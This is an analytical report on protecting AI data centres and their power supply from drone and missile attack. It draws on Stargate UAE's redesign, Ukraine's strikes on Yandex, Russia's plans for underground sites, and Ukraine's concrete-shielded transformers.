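In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce presented it as the largest AI campus outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. It is building the first phase, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The first 200 megawatts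 were due to start up in 2026. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the purported building site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the map was correct. The site lies near an air base that hosts American troops, and Iran had already attacked the base during the war. The base's air defences might help protect the campus, but the base also gives an enemy a reason to fire at the area.

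Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was quietly revising its plan for the ten-square-mile Abu Dhabi campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of its six anonymous sources said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres spread across the country. Officials began the review soon after Iran started firing on its neighbours.

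According to the sources, the designers are adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and will probably use blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Officials are also considering putting some buildings underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The first phase would go ahead on its present site with some changes to protect it from air attack, and most of the dispersal would affect the later phases.

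G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details to meet the security and resilience standards expected of such a project. This is compatible with the sources' account, since the first phase is continuing and G42 did not deny that the rest might change. OpenAI reported "good progress" and did not mention a redesign. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and completion dates.

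Later coverage adds little about the redesign. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, repeated the Reuters account three days later and added that Dubai might also put parts of its new airport underground. In late October Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, wrote about the campus's electricity use, which at full capacity could be as much as a quarter of what the whole country uses now. Moving the buildings apart would not reduce that demand.

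The war has not stopped construction. State-backed companies kept building the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the fighting, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, was continuing with plans for more than six gigawatts. Fear of Iran led the UAE to change the campus design, which is a real setback, but there is no sign yet that it has led either country to build less.

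The plan is better at limiting the damage from each strike than at keeping the sites out of reach. The UAE is about the size of Austria, so a drone that can reach one site can probably reach most of the others. The mountains lie towards the Strait of Hormuz, on the side of the country nearer to Iran, so sites there would rely on rock for protection rather than distance. If the network had five equal sites, losing one would remove a fifth of the computing instead of all of it. Whether the five sites could still train one model together depends on the links between them, a problem Microsoft is trying to solve with its Fairwater network.

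Building underground would be slower. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that burial makes construction take three to five times as long, a gigawatt site that would normally take 1 to 3.6 years would take 3 to 18. Few AI plans extend that far, which may be why officials are considering burying only some of the buildings. Russia, which also plans to bury data centres, faces the same trade-off between protection and speed.

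The UAE has two advantages over American companies. Construction has not started on much of the project, so its designers can still add protection to the plans, which Edouard Harris thought far easier than adding it later. The owner also has close ties to the government that controls the airspace, because the man who controls G42 is the national security adviser. The UAE can therefore plan air defences together with the buildings, while an American company would have to ask its government for them.

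Outsiders can also see fairly easily why the site was redesigned. Iran had attacked the country and published a map of the site. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat who was responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that Gulf states needed to reassure investors and foreign partners after the war. A government that buries data centres after an attack gives its neighbours less cause for suspicion than one that buries them beforehand, although Iran may see little difference as long as the chips are American.

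### The arithmetic of active defence

Interceptors are the part of the plan whose value is easiest to estimate. Suppose 20 drones approach a site and the defence has an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that it stops all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36 percent. On average one drone gets through. The chance that exactly one does is 38 percent, and the chance that two or more do is 26 percent.

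The table gives the chance that the defence stops every drone. The bottom row is for two separate layers of defence that each stop 95 percent of the drones reaching them, so one drone in 400 gets past both.

| Chance of stopping each drone | 5 drones | 20 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Below 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.75% | 99% | 95% | 78% |

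Even a defence with a high interception rate often fails once the attacker sends enough drones, and adding a second layer helps more than modestly improving the first. But the bottom row is right only if the two layers fail independently. If both depend on the same radar, one fault can disable them together, just as one war disabled two availability zones. The calculation also assumes that each interception is independent of the others. In practice, a defence may work almost perfectly on most nights and collapse on the night when the radar fails or more drones arrive than the crews can handle.

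A single drone that got through air defences would not destroy a campus of ten square miles, although in Bahrain one drone that missed still put a smaller site out of action. The harm depends on how much of the site relies on the part the drone damages, which is a reason to have spare power and cooling even behind good defences.

Dispersal makes active defence more expensive. With five sites, the attacker can still send all 20 drones against one of them, and the defender doesn't know which. Each site therefore needs about as much protection as the original campus, unless the interceptors can cover several sites or move quickly between them. The government pays for up to five times as much equipment, but loses a fifth as much computing in a successful raid.

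Shooting down drones with American Patriot air-defence missiles also costs far more than the drones themselves. Public estimates from before the war put an Iranian Shahed attack drone at roughly $20,000 to $50,000 and the newest Patriot missile at about $4 million. At $35,000 each, 20 drones cost $700,000. Firing one Patriot missile at each drone costs $80 million, over 100 times as much, and crews would often fire two.

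Comparing the price of interceptors with the price of drones is a little misleading, because the defender is protecting something far more valuable than a drone. A gigawatt site costs about $38 billion, so spending $80 million to stop a raid is worthwhile if it saves even a modest part of the site. But one such raid a week for a year would cost the attacker about $36 million and the defender more than $4 billion, around a tenth of the value of the site. The defender would also need more than 1,000 missiles, which would also be needed to defend other cities and bases.

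Cheaper interceptors change this. Ukraine has used small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Suppose one costs $5,000 and has a 50 percent chance of hitting its target. If the defence sends eight at each incoming drone, the chance that all eight miss is one in 256, and the chance of stopping all 20 attackers is 92 percent. The interceptors would cost $800,000, about as much as the attacking drones. If the crews have time to send them one at a time and stop when the target falls, they would use about two per drone and spend around $200,000, less than a third of what the attacker spent.

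The calculation holds only if each interceptor succeeds or fails independently, but bad weather or jamming could make them all fail at once. The price also excludes radars, crews and launch sites, which a government has to pay for even if no one attacks. Still, the defender no longer has to lose money on every raid by slow drones.

Small interceptor drones are far too slow to stop ballistic missiles, and Iran fired both missiles and drones at its neighbours. The UAE would still need multimillion-dollar interceptors to stop the missiles. China or Russia could fire many more missiles than Iran, so a training site that could afford to shoot down every Shahed would still be vulnerable to them.

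## Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Russia's plans to bury data centres

In October 2026, seven months after Iran struck Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex runs a search engine, taxis, food delivery, payments and email, and rents out computing through Yandex Cloud. It trains its own AI models, including YandexGPT, on three supercomputers, all of which were in buildings that Ukraine attacked.

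Kyiv called the strikes on Yandex a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the strikes as a new phase in a campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on. Ukraine was not trying to stop a bid for an AI monopoly, but the strikes are probably the best public evidence so far of what happens to AI chips when a drone hits the building that houses them.

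### Three sites in four nights

On the night of 7–8 October, drones started a fire at Yandex's site in Sasovo, a town southeast of Moscow. The fire injured no one, but the whole site stopped working, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The next night, drones hit the company's largest data centre, in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow, and knocked out several of its modules. A third attack, on the night of 10–11 October, shut down a site near Vladimir, east of Moscow. In four nights, Yandex lost two of its six main data centres and part of a third.

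Sasovo housed two of the supercomputers and Vladimir the third, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. The table's figures come from the November 2026 edition of the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026) summarises. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

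| Supercomputer | Site before the strikes | Nvidia A100 chips | Speed in tests (petaflops) | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | 1,592 | 21.5 | 107 |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | 1,088 | 16.0 | 140 |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | 1,096 | 12.8 | 172 |

The three supercomputers are small and old. The A100 dates from 2020 and does roughly a third of the work of an H100, the chip Epoch AI uses as its unit, so together they match about 1,200 H100s. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has more than 1,200 times as much computing power. Even before the strikes, Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) had dismissed Russia's chances of competing in AI.

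The disruption to everyday services was much easier to see, as Russians could not order taxis, pay for things or check their email. The outages also spread to companies and services that rented Yandex's servers, including banks, shops, news sites and an app that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan lost taxi and food delivery services too. On 11 October Yandex changed its user agreement to class drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control, for which it accepts no liability.

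A month later Yandex announced that it could not recover 2.84 percent of customer data in Yandex Cloud and had restored access to the rest. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) says the loss could be roughly 100,000 terabytes, based on the size of the business in 2025 and treating the 2.84 percent as a share of everything in Yandex Cloud. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) gives it as a share of the data that the strikes affected, which would make the loss smaller.

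Yandex said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. In Bahrain, by contrast, Amazon customers with copies in two zones could still lose everything. On 2 December the business daily Vedomosti reported that Yandex had also restored 99.99 percent of ordinary users' access to files on Disk, its file storage service.

### Two accounts of the damage

Within a week of the strikes, the independent science news outlet T-invariant interviewed four computing specialists, who were all convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. Their main reason was the cooling system, according to the article, which Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Yandex's data centres use fans to draw in outside air, filter it and blow it across the servers. This saves electricity in a cold country,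 but during a fire the fans can also draw in smoke.

A fire can ruin a server that the flames never reach. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so soot that settles on a circuit board can short-circuit it by connecting contacts that should stay apart. Smoke also leaves residues that corrode metal. According to T-invariant's article, cleaning would take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because Russia can't easily get more.

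The specialists acknowledged that much depended on the filters. They also thought liquid cooling would protect the equipment better. Yandex had begun installing it in the summer of 2026, but they doubted it had finished. This kind of smoke should be less dangerous at the largest American training sites, which already cool their chips with liquid, though a fire inside a hall could still fill it with soot.

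Yandex said nothing about the supercomputers for 18 days. On 26 October it announced that all three were undamaged, had been moved out of their old buildings and were being returned to service at more secure sites. They would continue training language models "once brought back online", according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that it would put each machine at a different site. The state news site Vesti noted that the company gave no date for finishing the work.

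| | T-invariant's specialists | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the supercomputers | Probably serious damage from fire and smoke | No damage |
| Basis | Knowledge of how this kind of cooling behaves in a fire | Direct access to the machines |
| What recovery requires | Cleaning, and new chips where cleaning fails | New halls with power, cooling and cabling |
| Delay this implies | Months, or years if many chips need replacing | Weeks or a few months |

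Yandex knows the condition of its own machines, but it had good reasons to play down any damage. Customers were deciding whether to stay, it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year that same week, and it would not want to confirm a Ukrainian success. The specialists had no such motive, but they had no access and were reasoning from how such halls generally work.

Both accounts may be partly true. Yandex might call servers undamaged if they needed a thorough clean but their chips still worked. Moving the servers to a new hall is mild evidence for the company's account, since ruined servers would hardly be worth moving. But a company might also move damaged servers to clean them or strip them for parts.

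Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. T-invariant had warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November. In that month's Top500, Chervonenkis was still three places ahead of Kazakhstan's best machine, but the list records a past test result and doesn't check whether a machine is still running, as a blogger on SecurityLab pointed out in October. If Chervonenkis dropped out of the list, Russia's best entry would be Galushkin, which ranks below both of Kazakhstan's machines. There seems to be no public confirmation that any of the three supercomputers was running again by early December, eight weeks after the first strike.

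So the strikes probably interrupted work on these machines for at least several weeks, and possibly for much longer. That range is very wide for anyone estimating how long an attack would delay a project. A satellite photograph can show a burnt roof but not whether the chips beneath it still work. The outages alone were enough for Ukraine's purposes, but a state trying to hold back a rival's AI project would need to know whether the chips had survived. It might not find out until the rival released its next model. It might also assume they had survived and strike again.

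### Moving the machines

If Yandex's account is right, the chips outlasted their buildings, and the company could resume training without buying new chips. This is a form of reconstitution, which means rebuilding lost capacity by making repairs, adding new chips or reassigning surviving ones. It worked partly because there was little to move. The three supercomputers consist of 472 servers with eight chips each. A server of that type draws at most about 6.5 kilowatts, so all 472 need roughly 3 megawatts, which many ordinary commercial data centres could supply.

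Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that Yandex had moved its key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance and that his ministry had helped it find additional ones, according to ServerNews. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the supercomputers don't depend on one another, a point repeated in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex could therefore put each one wherever it found room, whereas a single large machine would have needed one large building.

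Colossus 2 uses 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment, about 400 times as much as the Yandex machines use. Recent Nvidia designs typically use around 130 kilowatts per rack, so that is enough for more than 9,000 racks. Each weighs over a tonne and needs liquid cooling. No owner keeps an empty building of that size, because companies fill new data centres as fast as builders can finish them.

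The owner could divide the racks among dozens of smaller sites, where they could run smaller jobs but would be too far apart to train a single large model easily. Otherwise the racks would have to wait for new substations and cooling plants. Even if the chips survived an attack, they might sit in a warehouse for a year or two, so the three weeks or so that Yandex took to pack and move are a poor guide to how fast a gigawatt site could relocate.

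### Why six sites were not enough

Yandex had prepared for the loss of a data centre by regularly shutting down one of its six and moving that centre's work to the other five, according to a BBC report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* (2026). Ukraine hit three of the six, and after the third strike Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that it had run out of spare capacity.

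The spare capacity an owner needs grows quickly with the number of site losses it wants to survive. If the work is spread evenly over *n* equal sites and any *k* may fail, the remaining *n* − *k* sites must be able to carry all of it, so the owner has to build *n*/(*n* − *k*) times the capacity the work requires. With six sites, surviving one loss takes 1.2 times the capacity, surviving two takes 1.5 times, and surviving three takes twice as much.

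Suppose Yandex had just enough capacity to survive the loss of one site, so that its normal work filled five of its six sites. After losing two sites and half of a third, it would have had three and a half left, enough for 70 percent of the work. This is only an illustration, because the real sites are unequal and Yandex hasn't published its spare capacity, but it shows how a company could pass every drill and still fail in October.

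Having more, smaller sites makes spare capacity cheaper. With 24 sites, an owner can survive the loss of three by building only 14 percent more capacity than it needs. This helps if the attacker has few drones or few opportunities, but the advantage disappears if the attacker can keep going and hit half of the 24, as Ukraine hit half of the six.

By 18 October, Ukrainian drones had also struck a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building and one belonging to the social media company VK, according to *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* (Heins, 2026). Yandex had advised its customers to copy their data to three rivals, including VK's cloud business. Serhiy Petrenko, the former head of Yandex Ukraine, estimates that about 80 percent of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. As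 in the Gulf, the sites were far enough apart that one accident would not affect them all, but the same enemy could still reach them.

Training can cope with lost capacity better than taxi and payment services can, because customers need those services immediately. A company that loses a third of its training chips can still train the same model in about one and a half times as long. Yandex presumably gave training the lowest priority, since payments, email and hundreds of business customers also needed the surviving servers.

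AI companies would face the same choice, since they train models and serve customers on similar chips. A government that cared most about finishing a training run could order a company to cut off its customers and use the chips that served them for training. A country with a large AI industry has a much bigger reserve of such chips than Yandex had.

### Nets, bunkers and mines

The Russian government responded within three weeks. On 25 October the business daily Kommersant reported that the Ministry of Digital Development had approved recommendations for protecting data centres from drones. According to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026), they apply to planned, unfinished and working sites, whoever owns them.

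The ministry sorts important data centres by the harm an outage would cause. The top category, K1, covers strategic sites whose loss would disrupt the work of the state for an hour or more. K2 covers sites that support a region or an industry, where an outage might last four hours or more. K3 covers corporate sites whose loss would mainly hurt the company.

The ministry wants owners of existing sites to make them harder to see from the air, reinforce them, and add jamming and other defences against drones. It wants strategic sites still under construction to be built underground or in bunkers. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) adds that the protective structures must keep cooling and power running as well as the server halls. The ministry also wants a centre through which operators can reach the emergency services, the police and the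 army, which American data centre owners also lack.

These categories suit a government worried about tax records and payments. A supercomputer used only to train models would probably fall into K3, because a halted training run disrupts nobody for weeks or months. A state worried about losing its lead in AI would have to rank sites by how long their loss would delay a project, which would put training sites near the top.

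Operators had already begun to hang anti-drone netting, and the industry representatives who spoke to Kommersant generally thought the measures would work. According to The Insider, the measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10 percent. That figure covers the whole package, which for most owners presumably means nets, camouflage and jammers, so it is a poor guide to the price of digging. The increase looks small beside Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of the cost of burying a site, but they had much larger sites in mind.

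Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, plans to build underground and is discussing a data centre with Nornickel, a mining company experienced in digging and underground safety, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Sources told Vedomosti that such a site could withstand drones and some missiles. It is less clear how well rock protects a site from heavy bombs, though Iran's enrichment plants provide evidence.

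A source at Rostelecom described burial as the last of three levels of protection, after keeping copies of the data at a backup site and spreading computing over several distant sites. That order makes sense for a company that mostly stores and moves information. Copies are cheap and would have saved nearly everything that Yandex's customers lost. A training site would also need spare chips.

The governor of Kemerovo, a coal region in Siberia, suggested putting data centres in worked-out open pits and quarries. Heins reports that he wanted to use their natural protection from bombing. But an open pit has no roof, so much of the safety would come from Kemerovo's distance from Ukraine, roughly 3,000 kilometres.

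Mines also present engineering problems that netting doesn't. Rock carries heat away slowly, so nearly all the heat from the servers has to travel back to the surface through pipes or ventilation shafts. Mines are often damp, and condensation can corrode equipment or cause short circuits, so the operator has to use more electricity to dry the air. A data centre in a former olivine mine at Lefdal in Norway manages its heat well by using cold water from the neighbouring fjord, but most Russian mines have no fjord beside them. A buried training site would also need far more cooling than a store of backup copies, and its power would still have to come from the surface.

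Yandex chose quicker measures. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex Cloud opened new availability zones at undisclosed locations and made backups automatic for its customers. Automatic backups directly address the cause of most of the permanent losses. Secrecy may also help while Yandex rents small halls in other people's buildings, but it would do little to protect a gigawatt site with its own substation.

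### Copies abroad

Hale's *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers* (2026) reports that President Putin announced the change in early November. It was a sharp one, since Russian law had for a decade required companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers inside the country. Yandex set up servers in Kazakhstan in 2024, and VK Cloud has two zones there. Ukraine would find it much harder to justify bombing a data centre in Kazakhstan than one in Kaluga.

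Ukraine had taken the same step before the fighting reached its own servers. In February 2022, about a week before the full-scale invasion, its parliament changed the law to let government bodies keep data in commercial clouds. In June, Microsoft reported that Russia had targeted a government data centre in an early cruise missile attack, and that the government had kept working because it had moved its systems to data centres across Europe. Amazon said it had helped move about 10 petabytes of data out of Ukraine, a tenth of what Yandex Cloud may have permanently lost.

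Both companies had something to sell, but their main point is hard to dispute. Russia has hit Ukrainian data centres repeatedly, including several attacks in Kyiv in September 2026, and the Ukrainian state still has its records. Heins says Moscow has difficulty inflicting comparable damage on Ukraine because Russia's own digital infrastructure is so centralised. Russia had more to lose from a contest over data centres, but it attacked Ukraine's anyway. This counts against the idea that exposed sites on both sides keep the peace, though the two countries were already at war and had few restraints left.

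The copies Ukraine keeps abroad are mostly of public data, so they don't protect a private firm whose only server is in Kyiv. They also protect less well against hackers than against missiles. In December 2024 a cyberattack that Ukraine blamed on Russia took down the justice ministry's registers of property, companies and births, and restoring them all took about a month.

Keeping copies abroad gave Ukraine mainly political protection, because Russia would have had to attack NATO countries to destroy them, which it had good reason to avoid. An American company that trained part of its models in allied countries would gain little protection, because an attack on a site in the United States is already an attack on a nuclear power. The company would also have to trust the host government with its chips and models. A smaller country with powerful allies would gain much more, provided those allies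 had computing capacity to spare.

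## Power and cooling: Ukraine's shielded substations and a gigawatt site

Ukraine could copy its records to servers abroad, but it had to defend its power grid in place. Russia has attacked the grid every winter since October 2022, and Ukraine has put much of its most valuable electrical equipment inside concrete. A gigawatt site needs the same kinds of equipment, so Ukraine's results are the best available guide to how well an owner could protect such a site.

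### What a substation does

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because less of it is lost as heat. The power in a line is its voltage multiplied by its current, while the heat lost in the wires rises with the square of the current. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage cuts the current to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth. Homes and computers need far lower voltages, so substations bring the voltage down in stages.

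A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. In its simplest form, it has two coils of wire around an iron core. Current in the first coil creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the second. If the second coil has a third as many turns, its voltage is a third as high. Many of Ukraine's largest units are autotransformers, in which the two circuits share part of one coil to save copper and weight. Even so, one that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development paid for weighs 150 tonnes and cost $4.3 million, according to Shevchuk's *Ukraine has received a 150-tonne transformer worth $4.3 million from international partners*. A similar unit from Lithuania can serve up to 200,000 households, according to Rebuild Ukraine, a trade exhibition. The coils sit in a tank of oil, which insulates and cools them but can burn.

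Smaller equipment stands in an open yard around the transformers. Circuit breakers cut off the current when there is a fault, relays trigger the breakers, and measuring devices track voltage and current. These items are cheaper and easier to replace than a transformer, but the substation can't work safely without them.

### Three levels of protection

In 2023 Ukraine split the work of shielding substations between the Restoration Agency, a state body, which took 22, and Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, which took 63. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news outlet Business Censor, describes the three levels of protection they planned. A single substation can cover several dozen hectares, so the two higher levels were only for the transformers that would be hardest to replace.

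| Level | Structure | Meant to withstand | Cost | Progress by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and gabions (wire baskets filled with stone or sand) | Shrapnel | Not published | Installed first, around key equipment |
| II | Reinforced-concrete shelter around a transformer | Drones and missile fragments | About 120 million hryvnias ($3 million) each at Ukrenergo's sites | 74 transformers inside, 45 more shelters under construction |
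| III | Much larger permanent structure | A direct hit by a single missile | About 4.5 billion hryvnias (roughly $100 million) per contract | None finished |

The third level proved too expensive. The Restoration Agency signed 22 contracts worth 98 billion hryvnias, five times what it had agreed to pay for Level II at its substations. Foreign donors refused to finance such a costly design before it was tested, and work stopped at most of the sites in 2024. According to UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun*, Denys Shmyhal, then prime minister, called the third level an experiment and expected to complete only one or two. A year later the structures were between 10 and 56 percent built.

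Corruption and weak oversight also raised costs. A commission of Ukraine's parliament found that Ukrenergo paid roughly market prices for its shelters, while the Restoration Agency paid three to four times as much. In recordings that anti-corruption investigators released in 2025, people connected with the state nuclear company discussed raising their kickback on protective structures from 10 to 15 percent. NV's *Price of concrete shelter for Kyiv power site surges to $10M* (2026) reports that the price of one project near Kyiv rose from 88 million to 420 million hryvnias. In March 2026 the government set aside another 22 billion hryvnias, partly for smaller substations, water utilities and railways. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine has classified the prices for the protection of energy facilities* reports that the government has made the prices secret, which may deny Russia some information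 but also makes overcharging harder to spot.

### What the shelters saved

By October 2025 Russia had destroyed one of the 74 transformers in Level II shelters. The 98% figure in Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025) comes from Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs the Energy Industry Research Center in Kyiv. He said a heavy missile had hit the destroyed transformer's shelter directly. He also described a site that took 13 hits in one attack and kept working. Shmyhal, by then energy minister, said some shelters had survived as many as 20 drone hits, according to UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*.

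The 98 percent figure includes shelters that Russia may never have hit, so it overstates the chance of surviving an attack. The Restoration Agency says its shelters withstood strikes at more than 14 substations. If those were the only ones hit, one loss would mean a survival rate of about 93 percent, which is still high. Substations with unfinished shelters lost several transformers in late 2024, which also suggests that the concrete protects them.

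Most of these figures come from Ukrainian officials who had money and reputations invested in the programme, but the parliamentary commission, which was highly critical of the spending, also found that the shelters worked. The International Energy Agency (IEA) was more restrained, saying that concrete and air defence together had repelled some recent attacks and that Ukraine needed to invest more. Ukrinform's *Russia uses new tactic for attacks at Ukrainian energy grid* points out that a shelter that stops drones may fail against a ballistic missile.

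Shelters are cheaper than interceptors over repeated attacks because a shelter can take more than one hit, while a missile can be used only once. Shmyhal put the price of a Level II shelter at under $3 million, about what he gave for one Patriot missile. Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities* reports his conclusion that passive protection preserves the transformers.

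### Spare capacity and spare parts

Officials disagree about how much of the grid the shelters cover. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*, Ukrenergo had shielded more than half its transformers by the end of 2025 for about $300 million and expected to finish by the summer. But in November 2026 Serhiy Nahornyak, a member of parliament's energy committee who had visited the substations, said that only a third were inside concrete and that Russia was successfully destroying the rest, according to Texty.org.ua's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026). Part of the gap may come from counting different things, since a substation with one shelter can still have two unprotected transformers.

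Sheltering only some of a grid's transformers can protect much of its supply if the grid has spare capacity. Volodymyr Kudrytsky, the former head of Ukrenergo, said in November 2025 that Ukraine had 160 to 180 large transformers, able to carry two to three times the country's consumption. More than 70 had shelters, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025) reports that he thinks these could serve all or nearly all of the country. If 70 is about 41 percent of the total, they could carry between 82 and 124 percent of demand. That assumes they are where the power is needed, since a transformer near the Polish border does little for Kharkiv.

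Ukraine has also built up spares. Ukrenergo said in 2025 that its stock of high-voltage equipment was two to three times the normal level, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster hromadske. Japan gave Ukrenergo three autotransformers worth more than $20 million (Interfax-Ukraine, *Japan hands over 3 autotransformers worth more than $20 million to Ukrenergo*, 2026). Lithuania has sent more than 200 transformers, mostly for local networks. Ukraine's energy ministry wants to create a national reserve.

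Ivan Yuryk, a member of Ukrenergo's board, told a business conference on 24 November 2026 that donors had given the company more than €1 billion since the start of 2022, which it spent first on emergency stocks of equipment. Few factories make this equipment, so orders are still slow, and Ukraine also lacks contractors to build shelters and repair damage. Regional power companies are worse off. Kharchenko says the prices their regulator sets include nothing for shelters, so a director who built one could go to prison.

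### Russia changes its aim

DSnews.ua's *Росія змінила тактику ударів по електропідстанціях* (2026) reports Yuryk as saying that Russia now tries to damage as much of the open yard as possible because the autotransformers are fairly well protected. Crews can repair much of the damage from a single attack in two or three hours if no second strike follows, but the wider attacks take far longer to repair. This supports Karl Mueller's warning that when protection is partial, an attacker can look for whatever the owner has left exposed.

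Ukrenergo has also started covering substations' main control rooms. Nahornyak says three underground relay buildings have worked well, but that 84 substations need one. The company has also put one whole substation in an underground bunker and begun a second, at tens of millions of dollars each. In *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*, Aris (2026) puts the cost of sheltering roughly 100 substations at about $100 million. That can't be the cost of burying them, which would be billions.

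Ukraine cannot physically protect thousands of kilometres of power lines, according to Ivan Hryhoruk, an engineer interviewed by Kurylenko (2026) in *Повністю захистити ЛЕП неможливо*, so it relies on repairing them quickly. Crews need one to several weeks to replace a tower on a main line, partly because the concrete has to set, but they can put up a temporary bypass in three to seven days. Grid operators also build lines in rings, so that if one side is cut, power can reach a town from the other.

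The shelters have saved transformers but have not prevented blackouts. Millions of Ukrainians went without heating and power in the winter of 2025–26. On 3 November 2026 Russia launched 289 drones and 76 missiles in the year's largest attack on the energy system (Culverwell 2026, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*), and parts of Kyiv had no power for more than a day. The electricity supply also depends on power stations, railways that bring coal, and repair crews who can't work safely during air-raid alerts (Culverwell 2026, *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine’s energy grid this winter*).

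A training run can restart from its last saved copy, so a day without power is a small loss. Losing a transformer without a spare could stop the run for years, so an AI company would most need to protect its transformers, which are also the equipment Ukraine has protected best.

### Shelters for a gigawatt site

A gigawatt site supplied through 250-megawatt transformers needs four of them, and a fifth lets it lose one without slowing down. Sheltering all five would cost about $15 million at Ukrenergo's usual price, or $50 million at the disputed Kyiv price. That is 0.04 to 0.13 percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site would cost.

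Idle chips are far more expensive. If the site's $26 billion of servers and networks stay useful for five years, each idle day wastes about $14 million. The shelters would pay for themselves by preventing one to four idle days. A spare autotransformer at the price of the Japanese ones, about $7 million, would pay for itself by preventing half a day.

An owner in peacetime should therefore buy both a shelter and a spare, but may have to wait up to four years for the spare. A shelter needs only concrete, steel and builders. Nahornyak calls it a standard structure and thinks Ukraine could have built them across the whole country in one to two years. An American owner could build shelters while the data centre was under construction.

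Ukraine's grid can route power around a ruined substation, and its transformers have ample spare capacity because they were sized for more consumption than the country now has. An AI training site lacks both advantages because it is in one place and its owner has no reason in peacetime to build two or three times the electrical capacity it needs. Two substations on different sides of the campus, fed by different lines, would give the site some of the same flexibility.

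Todd Stein, an investor, argues for going further in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (2026). He thinks companies should compare the savings from large, concentrated sites with the cost of losing one, and that spreading capacity over many smaller sites may be cheaper in the long run. He groups data centres with refineries and power plants and gives no figures, but data centres, unlike refineries, may need to exchange data with each other thousands of times a minute.

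### Generating power on site

Many data-centre owners now build their own gas-fired power stations, mostly because the grid can't connect them fast enough. A site that makes its own power doesn't depend on long transmission lines or the utility's equipment, so hackers can't cut its supply by getting into the utility's control systems. The grid operator also can't cut the site off in an emergency to keep homes supplied. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new customers, including data centres, to accept such cuts.

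A site that generates its own electricity from gas depends on a pipeline. A one-gigawatt gas plant that is 40 percent efficient would burn nearly 6 million cubic metres of gas a day, far too much to store in ordinary tanks. Gas and electricity supplies can also fail together. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped some of the equipment that produced and moved gas, which left power stations short of fuel and made the cuts worse.

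Diesel is easier to store, but a gigawatt of diesel generators would use about 6 million litres a day, or 200 lorry loads. Diesel can power a site through a repair of a few days, but one that has to replace a large transformer needs another source of power.

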